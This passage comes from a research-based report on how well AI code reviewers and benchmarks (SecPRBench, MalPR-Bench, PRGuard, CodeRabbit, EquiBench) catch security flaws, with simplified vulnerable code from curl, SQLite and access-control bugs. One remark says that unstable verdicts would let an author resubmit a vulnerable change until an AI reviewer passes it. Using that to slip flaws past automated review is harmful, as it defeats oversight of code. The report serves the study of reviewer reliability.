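One such case is a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring files over a network. The change affected SMB, the protocol Windows uses for shared folders. rat5ak (2026) explains the flaw in *CVE-2026-3805*. When an address ends in `share2/file2`, curl stores that text in memory belonging to the connection, and the request for the file keeps only a pointer to `file2` within that text. If the user has just fetched another file from the same server, curl can reuse the earlier connection, so it discards the new one along with the text. The request still points to the discarded memory, and curl reads from there when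 it writes its next message to the server.

By then the memory may hold something else, and curl could send that to the server. It is also likely to crash. The essential line of the repair, by Eissing (2026), in *File curl-CVE-2026-3805.patch of Package curl.43132*, gives the request its own copy:

```
- req->path = slash;
+ req->path = strdup(slash);
```

The line looks harmless, and it is as long as the connection outlasts the request. Eissing also deleted a comment saying that the path would point to freed memory if the connection ended first. Whoever wrote the comment presumably believed this couldn't happen.

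All eight models reported a problem in the right file. Four reported that curl leaked the text, meaning it never freed the memory, when in fact curl freed the memory too early. The three GPT models called the line a logic error. GLM 5.3 came closest. It identified that the path pointed into the connection's memory, but it treated this as a leak and a possible future hazard. Sonnet 4.6 would have given that answer credit, but Opus 5.5 did not, and Yang and colleagues agreed with Opus.

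That marking is strict but fair, because a wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong repair. The leak may have been real, since Eissing's patch also frees the old text before replacing it. But a developer who fixed only the leak would have left the vulnerability in place, and might have thought the review had caught the problem, though careful reading of GLM's report could well have led them to the vulnerability too.

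Few rules based on length would have sent this change to a specialist. It has fewer than ten changed lines, and `lib/smb.c` doesn't sound like a security file, so Cloudflare's published rule would probably class it as trivial. Missing the flaw would have done little harm in this case. curl's *CVE-2026-3805* (2026) gives it a medium rating but calls the risk "minimal", because an attacker would find it extremely hard to exploit and any program that made such requests would probably have crashed first. SecPRBench counts all misses equally, so its recall figures can't show how much damage the missed flaws would have done.

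### Thirty where 46 was needed

Seven of the 265 changes tried to repair or harden the program and left an existing vulnerability in place, but didn't introduce a new one. An example comes from the ZIP archive extension of SQLite, a small database engine that many other programs include.

A ZIP archive describes each of its files twice, in a short header just before the file's data and in a longer record in a directory at the end of the archive. Excluding variable-length parts such as the file's name, the header is 30 bytes long and the directory record is 46. The original code, from SQLite (2017), jumped to where a directory record was supposed to start without checking that the archive was long enough to contain one. Somebody could therefore make a damaged archive that caused SQLite to read past the end of it, into whatever was next in memory.

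The attempted repair added a length check but used the wrong size. In simplified form:

```
+ if (bytes_left < 30) reject(archive);
  read_directory_record(46);
```

SQLite now rejects the archive if 20 bytes are left, but if 35 are left, the archive passes the check and SQLite reads 11 bytes too many. Yang and colleagues confirmed that the same damaged archive triggered the flaw before and after the change.

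The mistake is harder to see in the real code, which uses the names `ZIPFILE_LFH_FIXED_SZ` for the size of the header and `ZIPFILE_CDS_FIXED_SZ` for the size of the directory record. Either name would look reasonable in a length check, and a diff that uses one may not show its value. A reviewer has to know which kind of record the code is about to read.

This change would look safe to many graders. Meta's AI reviewer, for instance, counts extra defensive checks as a sign of safety. SQLite was slightly safer with the faulty check than with none, so a grader that checks only whether the change makes the program worse would correctly conclude that it doesn't. The harm is that the maintainers may consider the flaw fixed and stop looking.

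### Harder flaws and longer changes

Averaged over the eight models, recall was 73.1% for memory errors, such as curl's, and 51.5% for logic errors, in which the program handles memory correctly but follows a wrong rule. Logic errors account for 13 of the 23 flaws that no model found. About a third of the logic errors are in V8, where recall was low in general, but outside V8 every model's recall was still 4 to 22 percentage points lower for logic errors than for memory errors.

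This gap matters to a company like Vercel. SecPRBench contains only C, C++ and Rust code, and almost half its flaws are memory errors. JavaScript manages memory automatically, so a web application's own code rarely has such flaws. Its vulnerabilities are more often logic errors, such as a missing permission check. The lower figure may therefore be the better guide for web applications, although a logic error in V8 has little in common with one that lets customers see each other's orders.

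Recall also fell when explaining a flaw required several files, from 69.6% for flaws that needed one file to 38.5% for those that needed five or more. Longer changes account for only part of this drop. Among changes that touched at least six files, recall was 59.0% for flaws that needed one file and 38.6% for those that needed five or more.

The size of the change was only weakly associated with detection. Every model did somewhat worse on changes to more than five files, though for GPT-5.6 sol the difference could be chance. Companies that give short changes a lighter review therefore run a risk, because a short diff doesn't reliably make a flaw easy to find.

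SecPRBench can't show whether short changes are less likely to contain a vulnerability, because it has no harmless changes to compare them with. The median change had 173 added and removed lines, so more than half were too long for Cloudflare's lighter tiers. That is somewhat reassuring about the tiers, but the remaining changes include ones like curl's.

### Two security tools with opposite effects

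Yang and colleagues also tested two harnesses made for security work. A *harness* is the program that gives a model its tools and directs its work. The eight models had run in general-purpose coding harnesses, and only one of the two security harnesses found more flaws than those did.

OpenAI's Codex Security lowered the recall of GPT-5.6 sol from 55.8% to 47.5%, at about five times the cost. With Codex Security, the model missed 31 flaws that it had found on its own, and in 21 of those cases it reported no findings at all. It also detected nine flaws that it had missed on its own. Yang and colleagues had restricted Codex Security to the diff and directly supporting code, and had turned off its ability to divide the work among several agents, so the full product might do better.

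Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised the recall of Claude Opus 5.5 from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes for which it finished both versions. It found all ten flaws that involved the timing of simultaneous operations, while no model in a general-purpose harness found more than six. It also found six of the 23 flaws that all eight models had missed.

The gain came from reporting more findings. The average rose from 2.5 to 8.4 per change, and the median cost rose about tenfold to $3.65. For each of those six flaws, the correct finding was in a list of 14 to 32 findings. Somebody would have to read the whole list, and quite possibly check each item, to benefit.

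The two harnesses seem to balance missed flaws against false alarms differently. OpenAI may have tuned Codex Security to avoid bothering developers over ordinary changes, and if so, fewer false alarms could justify its lower recall. SecPRBench's main test can't show that benefit, because every change in it contains a vulnerability.

### When the reviewer reports nothing

Yang and colleagues asked no model to grade the risk of a change. The nearest thing in their results to a reviewer that considers a change harmless is an empty report. They also gave the models a repaired version of every change, with the original flaw removed:

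| Reviewer | Empty reports on 265 flawed versions | Empty reports on 265 repaired versions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 1 | 7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 5 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 19 |
| GPT-6 sol | 14 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 41 | 107 |
| GPT-6 luna | 42 | 97 |
| MiniMax M3 | 53 | 64 |
| GPT-5.6 sol with Codex Security | 72 | 121 |

The middle column looks encouraging for the strongest models. Opus 5.5 missed 69 flaws but returned an empty report for only six of those changes. If a company had sent every change with at least one finding to a person, Opus 5.5 would have let through 2% of the flawed changes, GPT-5.6 sol 15%, and GPT-5.6 sol with Codex Security 27%.

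Part of that spread may come from differences in the instructions. The models run in Claude Code, including GLM and Opus, were told to report every plausible failure and to keep looking after each finding. The GPT models received a shorter request that limited their findings to the files the change touched. The model matters too, since GPT-6 sol had the same instructions as GPT-5.6 sol but returned about a third as many empty reports.

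The right-hand column is less encouraging. GLM reported findings on 264 of the flawed versions but also on 258 of the repaired ones, so a finding from GLM is almost no evidence that the flaw is there. GPT-5.6 sol reported findings on 224 flawed versions and 158 repaired ones. Suppose that one change in 100 contains a vulnerability and that harmless changes draw findings as often as these repaired versions do. A report from GPT-5.6 sol would then shift the chance of a vulnerability only modestly. A finding would raise it from one in 100 to about one in 70, and an empty report would lower it to about one in 260.

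Of the non-empty reports on repaired versions, 92% had at least one finding in a file that had held the flaw. If Yang and colleagues had counted naming the right file as a detection, the models would have counted as detecting the flaw in 75% of the repaired versions, where it no longer existed. That is more than the 63% of flawed versions in which they actually found it. Chen and colleagues likewise found that reviewers often block a flawed pull request without identifying the flaw.

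Some of these findings may be correct, because the repair removed one particular flaw and the rest of the change may contain others that nobody has reported. Yang and colleagues didn't check whether the findings on repaired versions were true. Their judge never gave credit for the original flaw on a repaired version, because the marking rule requires the flaw to be present. A reviewer could therefore have wrongly reported the removed flaw and received the same mark as one that reported nothing.

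SecPRBench therefore gives no false-alarm rate. Repaired versions are also a poor substitute for everyday changes, because each one modifies code where somebody has already made a security mistake. AI reviewers would presumably report far fewer findings on a new button colour or a corrected help page.

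## A test of whether reviewers block a change for the right reason

In SecPRBench, Yang and colleagues asked reviewers for findings but not for a decision on whether to block the change. A company that merges changes automatically needs that decision, and a reviewer can get it right for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues built MalPR-Bench (August 2026) to score the decision and the diagnosis separately.

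MalPR-Bench contains 89 vulnerable pull requests and 50 harmless controls, from 44 projects. Each control is the repaired counterpart of one of the vulnerable pull requests. For each vulnerable one, Chen and colleagues fixed in advance what the vulnerability is, which descriptions of it they would accept, and which facts a reviewer must establish. A review then gets three yes-or-no scores:

- *verdict*: the reviewer blocked the change;
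- *identification*: the review describes the affected behaviour, the missing or broken protection, and the consequence ("authorization issue" is too vague);
- *evidence*: the review also supports that description with the right facts and places in the code.

Two language models proposed the identification and evidence scores without being told which reviewer had written the review. Two people then jointly decided the scores on which the models disagreed and spot-checked those on which the models agreed.

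Of the vulnerable pull requests, Chen and colleagues set aside 14 to develop their own reviewer, PRGuard. Another 19 come from project histories in which a first fix was incomplete, and 44 are modified versions of published security fixes. The last 12 are the previously unknown vulnerabilities that PRGuard discovered.

### Somebody else's saved run

One of those 12 is the automation platform that let the user's own software supply the identifier of a saved run. The platform runs AI agents that can pause and wait for a person's decision, and the pull request added a way to resume a paused run. In outline, with plus signs for new code:

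```
+ resume(project from the web address, run_id from the request body):
+     check that the user may act in project
+     load_saved_run(run_id)

  load_saved_run(run_id):            (unchanged, in another file)
      return the saved run with this run_id
```

A user can pass the check with their own project and then supply the identifier of a run from someone else's, because the code never confirms that the run belongs to the project. Chen and colleagues carried out this attack on a test installation. It let them read the other project's conversation with its agent and make the decision that the agent was waiting for. They rated the severity at only 6.4 out of 10, partly because an attacker first needs a valid run identifier.

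CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer with more than 300,000 installations on GitHub's marketplace, blocked this pull request, citing a problem with how the user's browser displayed secrets. It therefore scores for the verdict but not for identification or evidence. A developer who fixed the display and resubmitted the change would have resolved CodeRabbit's only objection while leaving the vulnerability in place.

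### CodeRabbit on 31 pull requests

Because of CodeRabbit's cost and usage limits, Chen and colleagues ran it on only 31 of the vulnerable pull requests: the 19 from project histories and the 12 discoveries. They compared it with PRGuard running on the model DeepSeek v4-pro:

| Kind of vulnerability | CodeRabbit blocked | CodeRabbit identified | PRGuard blocked | PRGuard identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
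| Unsafe code, or a check that the change deletes (17) | 15 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| A needed check or update is missing (14) | 9 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| All (31) | 24 | 16 | 22 | 22 |

CodeRabbit blocked 24 changes, including all 16 whose vulnerability it identified. It blocked the other eight for the wrong reason, and six of those involved a missing check.

What counts as a block depends partly on interpretation. Chen and colleagues counted any security finding that CodeRabbit marked Critical or Major. CodeRabbit's *code review overview* defines Major as a significant problem that affects functionality or performance, and the company's newer documentation warns against combining severity and its other labels into a single ranking. Some teams might merge a change despite a Major finding. The identification scores don't depend on how blocks are counted.

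PRGuard's lead of 22 to 16 comes entirely from the 12 vulnerabilities it had discovered, of which it identified ten and CodeRabbit four. Each identified 12 of the other 19, but CodeRabbit did better on all three scores together, with 12 blocks that were both correct and properly supported, compared with PRGuard's nine. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the 12 discoveries favour the GPT-5.5 version of PRGuard, which made them, and treat the DeepSeek version as independent. But both versions gather evidence in the same way, so a vulnerability that one can find is probably easier than average for the other.

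Most of CodeRabbit's wrong-reason blocks also come from the discoveries. On the other 19 changes, it blocked 14 and identified the problem in 12, a much smaller gap. The 31 cases show that reviewers sometimes reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, but they don't reliably show how often.

Other researchers have found the same problem with different methods. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten older models on 114 known vulnerabilities and their repaired versions, and found that the models named the wrong cause in 30.3% of their correct verdicts. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed a harmless call to `sprintf` and praised the nearby use of `strncpy`, the actual flaw, as good practice.

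*Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 41 access-control flaws, which let users reach data or functions they shouldn't. With a small DeepSeek model, Claude Code reported a problem in 34 of the 41 places but identified the right operation in only 21. OpenAI's Codex CLI reported a problem in 40 and identified the right operation in 23. These researchers had also discovered the flaws themselves, so the set may again be unusual.

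### What a lucky block predicts

Suppose that a reviewer identifies the vulnerability with probability *i*, and otherwise blocks the change over something else with probability *b*. The chance of a block is then

*i + (1 − i) × b*

CodeRabbit identified three of the 14 missing checks, so *i* was 21%. It blocked six of the 11 changes where it missed the vulnerability, so *b* was 55%. The formula then gives 64%, or nine out of 14. A reviewer that identified nine of the 14 and never blocked a change for another reason would get the same result.

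CodeRabbit's 55% depends on what else the change contains. If a pull request lacks a check but gives CodeRabbit nothing else to object to, CodeRabbit's chance of blocking it falls to about 21%, while the other reviewer's stays at 64%. Short, tidy changes probably give a reviewer the least to object to, and they are also the changes that companies most want to merge unread.

Blocking a vulnerable change for the wrong reason still has some value, because it sends the change to a person. That person may notice the real flaw, even though the review directs their attention elsewhere. Chen and colleagues didn't test how often this happens.

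Two further experiments suggest that even when a model reasons about the right piece of code, its reasoning may not be reliable on other code. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, had six models write out their reasoning about C and C++ functions in a fixed format that a program could check. Errors in the reasoning were about as common when the verdict was correct as when it was incorrect. The study also compared vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. In 32% of 777 such pairs, the reasoning contained exactly the same errors for both versions, so those errors had little to do with the vulnerability.

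Lu and colleagues rewrote 100 small test programs without changing their behavior, for example by renaming variables and adding code that never runs. The models' score for getting both the verdict and its cause right fell by 26.7 points on average. A model that explains a flaw correctly in one pull request may therefore miss the same flaw in code that is written differently.

### How far away the evidence lies

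Chen and colleagues group vulnerabilities by where the evidence for them is located, and their four locations help explain which ones CodeRabbit missed. In 20 of the 31 shared cases, the changed lines were enough to prove the vulnerability. Four more cases needed unchanged lines in the same files. Five needed another file directly connected to the change, as with the saved runs, where the new code calls the faulty lookup.

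The remaining two needed a file with no such connection. In one case of this kind from the development set, a pull request changed how Authentik, an open-source login service, handles logins with a device code. The ordinary login path runs an access-policy check, which the device path needed too. But the files in the pull request never mention the ordinary path, so a reviewer can't reach it by following function calls. The reviewer has to realise that there is another way to log in and compare the two.

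CodeRabbit identified 16 of the 24 vulnerabilities that a reviewer could prove from the files in the pull request, and none of the seven that needed other files. If it made no difference which files held the evidence, a split this extreme would happen by chance only about once in 400 times. But zero out of seven is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 35% for vulnerabilities that need other files. Chen and colleagues tested CodeRabbit's pull-request reviewer, not the security product that the company says traces exploitable paths across files.

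Six of those seven cases are also missing checks, so distance may not be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues' case lists make it possible to separate the two for CodeRabbit:

| Vulnerabilities identified | Evidence in the pull request's files | Evidence in other files |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code or a deleted check | 13 of 16 | 0 of 1 |
| A missing check or update | 3 of 8 | 0 of 6 |

Missing checks seem to be harder even when all the evidence is close by. But the numbers in the left-hand column are small, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 5% of the time.

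Access to the whole program doesn't ensure that a reviewer blocks a change for the right reason. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex agent full access to seven vulnerable projects and ran it twice on each. It identified three of the four vulnerabilities that could be found from the pull request's files alone. For the three that required reading an unconnected file, it blocked the change in four of six runs but never named the vulnerability. Its decision differed between runs for two of those three.

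The agent may have needed better directions more than better access. In *ABSENTIA*, Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to audit whole web applications that contained 30 known access-control flaws. When the agent chose where to look, it found three. It usually declared itself finished early, after an average of 59 of its 200 permitted steps. When a program listed every route (an address and action the application responds to) and made the same model examine them one by one, the model found 19. A pull request narrows the search, so an undirected reviewer should do better there than in a full audit. But the diff points to the new code, and in a case like Authentik's the reviewer also needs to look at an old path that nobody changed.

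### Deleted checks and checks that were never there

The clearest contrast in MalPR-Bench is between two sets of modified security fixes. For the first set, Chen and colleagues took 37 real fixes and reversed the part that enforced the protection, so each diff deletes a check. For the second, they took seven real fixes and left out one of the checks that each should have added. One of the seven is from Navidrome, a music server. The full fix enforces permissions in four places, and the modified version leaves out a check of whether the user is an administrator.

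They ran PRGuard on both sets with two different models:

| Vulnerable change | Model | Identified | Blocked | Repaired controls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check deleted (37) | GPT-5.5 | 37 | 26 | 3 of 37 |
| Check deleted (37) | DeepSeek v4-pro | 37 | 33 | 3 of 37 |
| Check left out (7) | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 4 | 2 of 7 |
| Check left out (7) | DeepSeek v4-pro | 3 | 4 | 1 of 7 |

PRGuard identified every deleted check but fewer than half of the omitted checks. The test had only seven omitted checks, so the true rate for those could be from about 16% to 75%, which is still well below the result for deletions.

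A deleted permission check is easy to spot because the diff marks it with a minus sign. The result may not extend to deletions like Debian's, where the removed lines didn't look like protection. An incomplete fix such as Navidrome's is hard to spot for the same reason as SQLite's faulty length check. Every changed line makes the program safer, but the program is still vulnerable because a necessary line is missing.

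Duarte and colleagues point out that whether a check is missing depends on the application's own rules. A page that shows any invoice whose number the user enters has a vulnerability if invoices are private, but the same code is correct if the company's staff share all invoices.

A check can also exist and protect nothing. Yang, Kang and colleagues found this flaw in a business-intelligence platform, where users hold access tokens that let their programs log in. In simplified form:

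```
record = {owner: current_user, token: requested_token}
if current_user may not delete record: reject
delete(requested_token)
```

The first line names the current user as the token's owner, regardless of who owns it. The check therefore tests whether users may delete their own tokens, and everyone passes. Any logged-in user could delete another user's token if they knew its identifier. When the researchers showed a model this code and asked for authorization flaws, it reported none. When they asked whether the deletion was restricted, it cited the useless check. The same model found the flaw when it ran inside Claude Code and Codex CLI with access to the rest of the program.

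This kind of flaw is common, at least among those the researchers' tool can find. Of the 112 new vulnerabilities they report, 41 had a check on the wrong object and 40 had no check.

### How PRGuard gathers evidence before judging

Chen and colleagues designed PRGuard so that the model's first guess wouldn't determine which code it looked at. It works in this order:

1. A fixed program, with no AI, collects code related to the change. This includes functions that call the changed code and similar functions that might be expected to apply the same check.
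2. A model describes what changed. It may not propose a vulnerability yet, and it must mark anything the code doesn't establish as unknown.
3. PRGuard compares that description with 21 general patterns from the 14 development cases. A matching pattern can tell it to fetch more code, such as another function that does a similar job.
4. The model proposes possible vulnerabilities, each with a step-by-step attack and a note of any missing proof.
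5. In a separate call, the model tests each proposal against the code. It can ask for a few more definitions but can't switch to a new vulnerability.
6. Fixed rules turn the outcome into a verdict, and the model writes the review.

The GPT-5.5 version of PRGuard identified all 37 deleted checks but blocked only 26 of the changes, because PRGuard blocks a change only for an established vulnerability. A developer who reads the other 11 reviews will learn of the vulnerability, but a company that merges everything its reviewer doesn't block would merge those 11 changes.

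The extra evidence mattered most for missing checks. Chen and colleagues tested PRGuard on 12 such cases, first giving it only the diff. It blocked one with GPT-5.5, for the wrong reason, and none with DeepSeek. With the full procedure, it blocked six with GPT-5.5 and five with DeepSeek. The full procedure changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the additional code. Still, the diff-only result suggests that systems like Vercel's classifier could overlook missing checks, except where the subject of a change is enough to mark it high-risk.

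On the 19 cases from project histories, the full procedure helped PRGuard more with proving vulnerabilities than with finding them. With GPT-5.5, the number of vulnerabilities PRGuard identified rose from 13 to 14, while the number it supported with adequate evidence rose from 6 to 12.

PRGuard wrongly blocked five of the 50 controls with GPT-5.5 and four with DeepSeek. Five of 50 is consistent with a true false-alarm rate between about 4% and 21%. As with SecPRBench's repaired versions, everyday changes would probably cause fewer false alarms than these controls. CodeRabbit blocked none of the six controls that Chen and colleagues gave it, but six is too few to show that it raises fewer false alarms than PRGuard.

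All these scores come from a single run per change, and the verdicts are not very stable. When Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard again on the 44 modified fixes, eight verdicts changed between blocking and not blocking with GPT-5.5, and 11 with DeepSeek, while identification changed in only two and three cases, respectively. An author whose vulnerable pull request was blocked could therefore make a trivial edit, trigger another review and sometimes get it through.

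## Telling a rewrite that preserves behaviour from one that does not

Some changes get little scrutiny because somebody has called them refactors. Vercel's classifier treats refactors as low-risk, and Meta's AI reviewer counts refactoring that leaves behaviour unchanged as a sign of safety. But calling a change "just a refactor" is a strong claim, because it is true only if the old and new programs behave alike on every input, whatever happened beforehand.

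A reviewer produces a false high when it calls two equivalent programs different, and a false low when it calls two programs equivalent despite a difference that matters for security. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate these errors, so it is of limited use here.

### Why no procedure can settle every case

No program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. The reason goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936, which implies that no program can tell, for every program P, whether P eventually finishes or runs forever. Take any P that prints nothing, and compare these two programs:

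```
first:    print("done")

second:   run(P)
          print("done")
```

One program prints a message. A second runs some program P, discards its output, and then prints the same message. The two behave alike if P finishes, but if P runs forever, the second never prints anything. A procedure that could always tell whether two programs are equivalent could therefore also be used to determine whether any given P finishes, which is impossible to do for every P.

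Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *EquiBench* that no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs and always terminate. An algorithm can still succeed on many pairs if it is allowed to give up on others, and most everyday refactors are probably far easier than the worst case. But a reviewer that must answer yes or no can't give up, so it has to guess when it can't tell whether two programs are equivalent.

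### A permission check below a cache lookup

Here is an invented change to a program that stores confidential records. The program keeps recently used records in a *cache*, a fast temporary store that all users share.

```
  def get_record(user, id):
-     if not may_read(user, id): refuse()
      record = cache.get(id)
      if record: return record
+     if not may_read(user, id): refuse()
      record = database.load(id)
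      cache.put(id, record)
      return record
```

The author has moved one line, and the new function still contains every line of the old one. There is a good reason for the move, since checking permissions takes time and the program now skips the check for cached records.

But if Alice, who has permission, opens record 7, the program puts it in the cache. When Bob, who has no permission, then asks for record 7, the new version finds it there and returns it before reaching the check. The two versions differ in only one of four situations:

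| | Record not in the cache | Record in the cache |
|---|---|---|
| User has permission | Both return it | Both return it |
| User has no permission | Both refuse | Old version refuses, new version returns it |

A reviewer that sees only the diff can't tell whether this is a vulnerability, because that depends on caching code the diff doesn't show. If each user had a private cache, and the program emptied it whenever that user's permissions changed, the two versions would return the same records to the same people.

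Grading by subject would work better here. A simple script could flag for human review every change that adds, deletes or moves a call to `may_read`. It would rate some minor changes as high, and it would catch only calls to functions on its list.

### What type checks, tests and proofs can establish

A type checker checks that a program uses each value in a way its type allows. For example, it would reject code that divides a record by two. Both versions of `get_record` pass because they take and return the same types of values.

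Type checks and other checks by the compiler do catch many bad refactors. Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, collected 226 cases in which the automatic refactoring command of a Java programming tool had produced a faulty result. In 185 of them the new program didn't compile, so nobody could have run it. The other 41 compiled and behaved differently. In one, the tool IntelliJ IDEA moved an `if` statement into a function of its own:

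```
before:   if (c) print(x[0]); else print("ok");

after:    g(c, x[0]);       (g contains the same if statement)
```

Java works out the values in the brackets before it calls `g`. If `c` is false and the list `x` is empty, the old program prints "ok", but the new one fails because it tries to read an item that doesn't exist. As in the cache example, an operation that used to happen only after a check now happens without that check. Even experienced IntelliJ developers didn't understand the problem from the first bug report.

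Tests compare behaviour directly, but only on the inputs that somebody chose. An obvious test for `get_record` starts with an empty cache, requests a record as Bob and checks that the request is refused. Both versions pass it. A test catches the flaw only if Alice opens the record before Bob requests it, and a programmer who thought of that case would probably not have moved the line.

Even tiny functions can have too many possible inputs to test them all. One that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which would take some 10²² years to test at a billion a second. *Differential fuzzing* instead generates many inputs, runs both versions of the code on each and compares the results. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) reports that 19–22% of the refactorings by three older models, including GPT-4o, failed such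 a comparison. Most of those differences presumably had nothing to do with security, but the figure is a good reason not to assume that an AI agent's pull request preserves behaviour because it is labelled "refactor". Differential fuzzing can prove that two versions differ, but passing it doesn't prove that they always behave the same. It would expose the flaw in `get_record` only if it tried sequences of requests by different users.

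An equivalence prover can cover every input because it analyses the programs instead of running them. Chip designers already use such tools. According to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026), the tools return either a proof or a counterexample, and engineers use AI predictions of equivalence only as a filter before running them. Ordinary software is harder to check this way because its loops can run any number of times and its behaviour depends on databases, networks and other programs.

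In the cache example, a prover would have to show that anyone who finds a record in the cache is allowed to read it. The proof would fail because the cache is shared, and the failed step would show where the problem is.

A proof also depends on what its author counts as behaviour. For one group of programs, Wei and colleagues compare only the results in certain processor registers and ignore everything in memory. That is sensible for checking arithmetic, but a prover using this definition would accept the removal of a line that wipes a password from memory after use, because the line doesn't affect the result.

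### Judging by resemblance

Language models can try to judge whether two programs are equivalent without proving it, and Wei and colleagues built EquiBench to test how well they do this. The researchers automatically generated 2,400 pairs of programs, 400 in each of six categories, and asked 19 models whether each pair was equivalent. Half the pairs were, so guessing would score 50%.

| How the programs in a pair differ | Language | Average score | Best score |
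|---|---|---|---|
| One lacks some code, which may or may not have had an effect | C | 49.0% | 76.2% |
| Calculations reorganised for a graphics chip | CUDA | 53.4% | 63.8% |
| Machine instructions replaced by faster ones | x86-64 | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Two attempts at the same contest problem | Python | 68.6% | 89.0% |
| Renamed variables | Python | 78.1% | 96.5% |
| Two attempts, with renamed variables | Python | 68.5% | 88.5% |

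OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest overall, at 82.3%. The first category most resembles a cleanup that removes dead code, and the average model did no better on it than random guessing.

Wei and colleagues then used a plagiarism detector to measure how similar the programs in each pair looked. The more alike two programs looked, the more likely the models were to call them equivalent, so accuracy rose with similarity on equivalent pairs and fell on different ones. This is a problem for code review because the old and new versions of a file usually share nearly all their lines. A model that judges by resemblance would tend to miss changes in behaviour between versions that look nearly identical, as the two versions of `get_record` do, and so produce false lows.

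o3-mini's scores on the CUDA pairs seem to contradict this. It recognised 90.5% of the different pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones, so it erred heavily towards false highs. However, the researchers had made the different pairs from unrelated programs, which are easy to tell apart. In a test closer to a real mistake, they took an equivalent pair that o3-mini had judged correctly and deleted one line that makes parallel threads wait for each other, so that a thread could read data before another had finished writing it. The model still called the programs equivalent, and did so again when they deleted a different line of the same kind. It got both right after a hint about the missing lines. A diff would have given a similar hint, though it helps much less when a line has only moved.

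The newest models in EquiBench date from April 2025. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2025), in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, found that earlier models were barely better at the task than simple text matching. Some of this weakness remains. Oza, Govil and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, found that applying random sequences of simple edits to pairs of programs significantly lowered the accuracy of leading models.

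### Current models

*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, November 2026) has the newest results. It tested five models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 200 pairs of programs in two small invented languages. Each model first gave a verdict and explained it in its own words, and all five were right at least 66% of the time.

A model could reach the right verdict through a wrong argument. In one pair of programs, both draw a row of pixels and reset two running values, *x* and *y*, to zero for each pixel. The first program resets them after finishing a pixel, and the second does so just before starting the next. Opus 5.5 correctly judged the programs equivalent, but claimed that *x* and *y* have the same values in both programs at the start of every round of the main loop. Wang and colleagues traced a run in which, at the start of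 the second round, the first program held (0, 0) and the second held (5, 0). The difference was harmless because the second program reset its values before using them. In another pair of programs, a mismatch at that point might change the behaviour, and a model that overlooked it could wrongly call the programs equivalent.

The researchers therefore also asked for proofs in a format that a program can check. The model must break both programs into matching pieces and state exactly what is true before and after each piece. For the pixel programs, it must describe what is true at the start of each round, which requires three cases: before the first pixel, between pixels and after the last. Opus 5.5 found all three once the format required it to look for them.

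Without feedback, the checker accepted between 36% and 94% of the models' proofs, depending on the model. When the models could see which step had failed and try again, the overall acceptance rate rose from 56.4% to 80%, and the two strongest models passed 97%. For small programs, the best models can now usually supply a proof that the checker can verify. A company could require such a proof before letting a refactor skip human review, although a web application with a database and a shared cache is far more complicated than anything in this test.

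All 200 pairs were equivalent, so the 66% measures only how well the models avoid calling equivalent programs different. A model that answered "equivalent" every time would have scored 100%. The individual steps give a better clue to how often the models miss real differences. An automatic solver had refuted 411 claims about pieces of the programs, and the models accepted 27 of them (6.6%).

The study by Gheyi and colleagues has the opposite limitation. All 226 of its refactorings are faulty, so a model that called every change faulty would score perfectly. GPT-5.4 recognised 93.8% of the faults, missing about 14, and the small open model GPT-OSS-20B recognised 80.5%. A compiler catches 185 of the 226, so a model is most useful on the other 41. If all the misses were among those, GPT-5.4 recognised only about 66% of the faults a compiler would let through. The original programs also averaged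 11 lines, which makes the task much easier than judging a real pull request.

Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi (2026), in *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, came closer to code review by giving GPT-OSS-20B only the diff. The model judged 217 rewrites by Rope, a Python refactoring tool, and helped them find 13 distinct bugs in the tool, 12 of which Rope's developers accepted. In one, Rope deleted a function called `extend` from a special kind of list. The program still ran because it used the `extend` of Python's ordinary lists instead, but that version didn't convert each item as the deleted function had. If the deleted function had checked permissions, the same refactor would have removed the check without causing an error.

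Oliveira and colleagues report high recall with some false alarms. They measured recall against the labels of one experienced programmer who, like the model, saw only the diff. As in Vercel's comparison, a problem that both the model and the programmer overlooked would not count as a miss. They also told the model to assume that any renaming was consistent in files it couldn't see. That is usually true, but a reviewer of a refactor needs to check it.

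### Names, comments and the order of answers

Refactors often rename variables and rewrite comments, and both can sway a model that judges code. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models as judges of programs, repairs and tests. All 26 were sensitive to variable names, misleading comments and the order of two competing answers.

In an earlier version of *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), which has 5,352 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, swapping the order of the answers changed accuracy by up to 14%. A less prominent experiment may matter more for code review, because a reviewer seldom has to choose between two answers. Ten models scored programs one at a time, from 1 to 5, and gave the correct and the incorrect program the same score about half the time.

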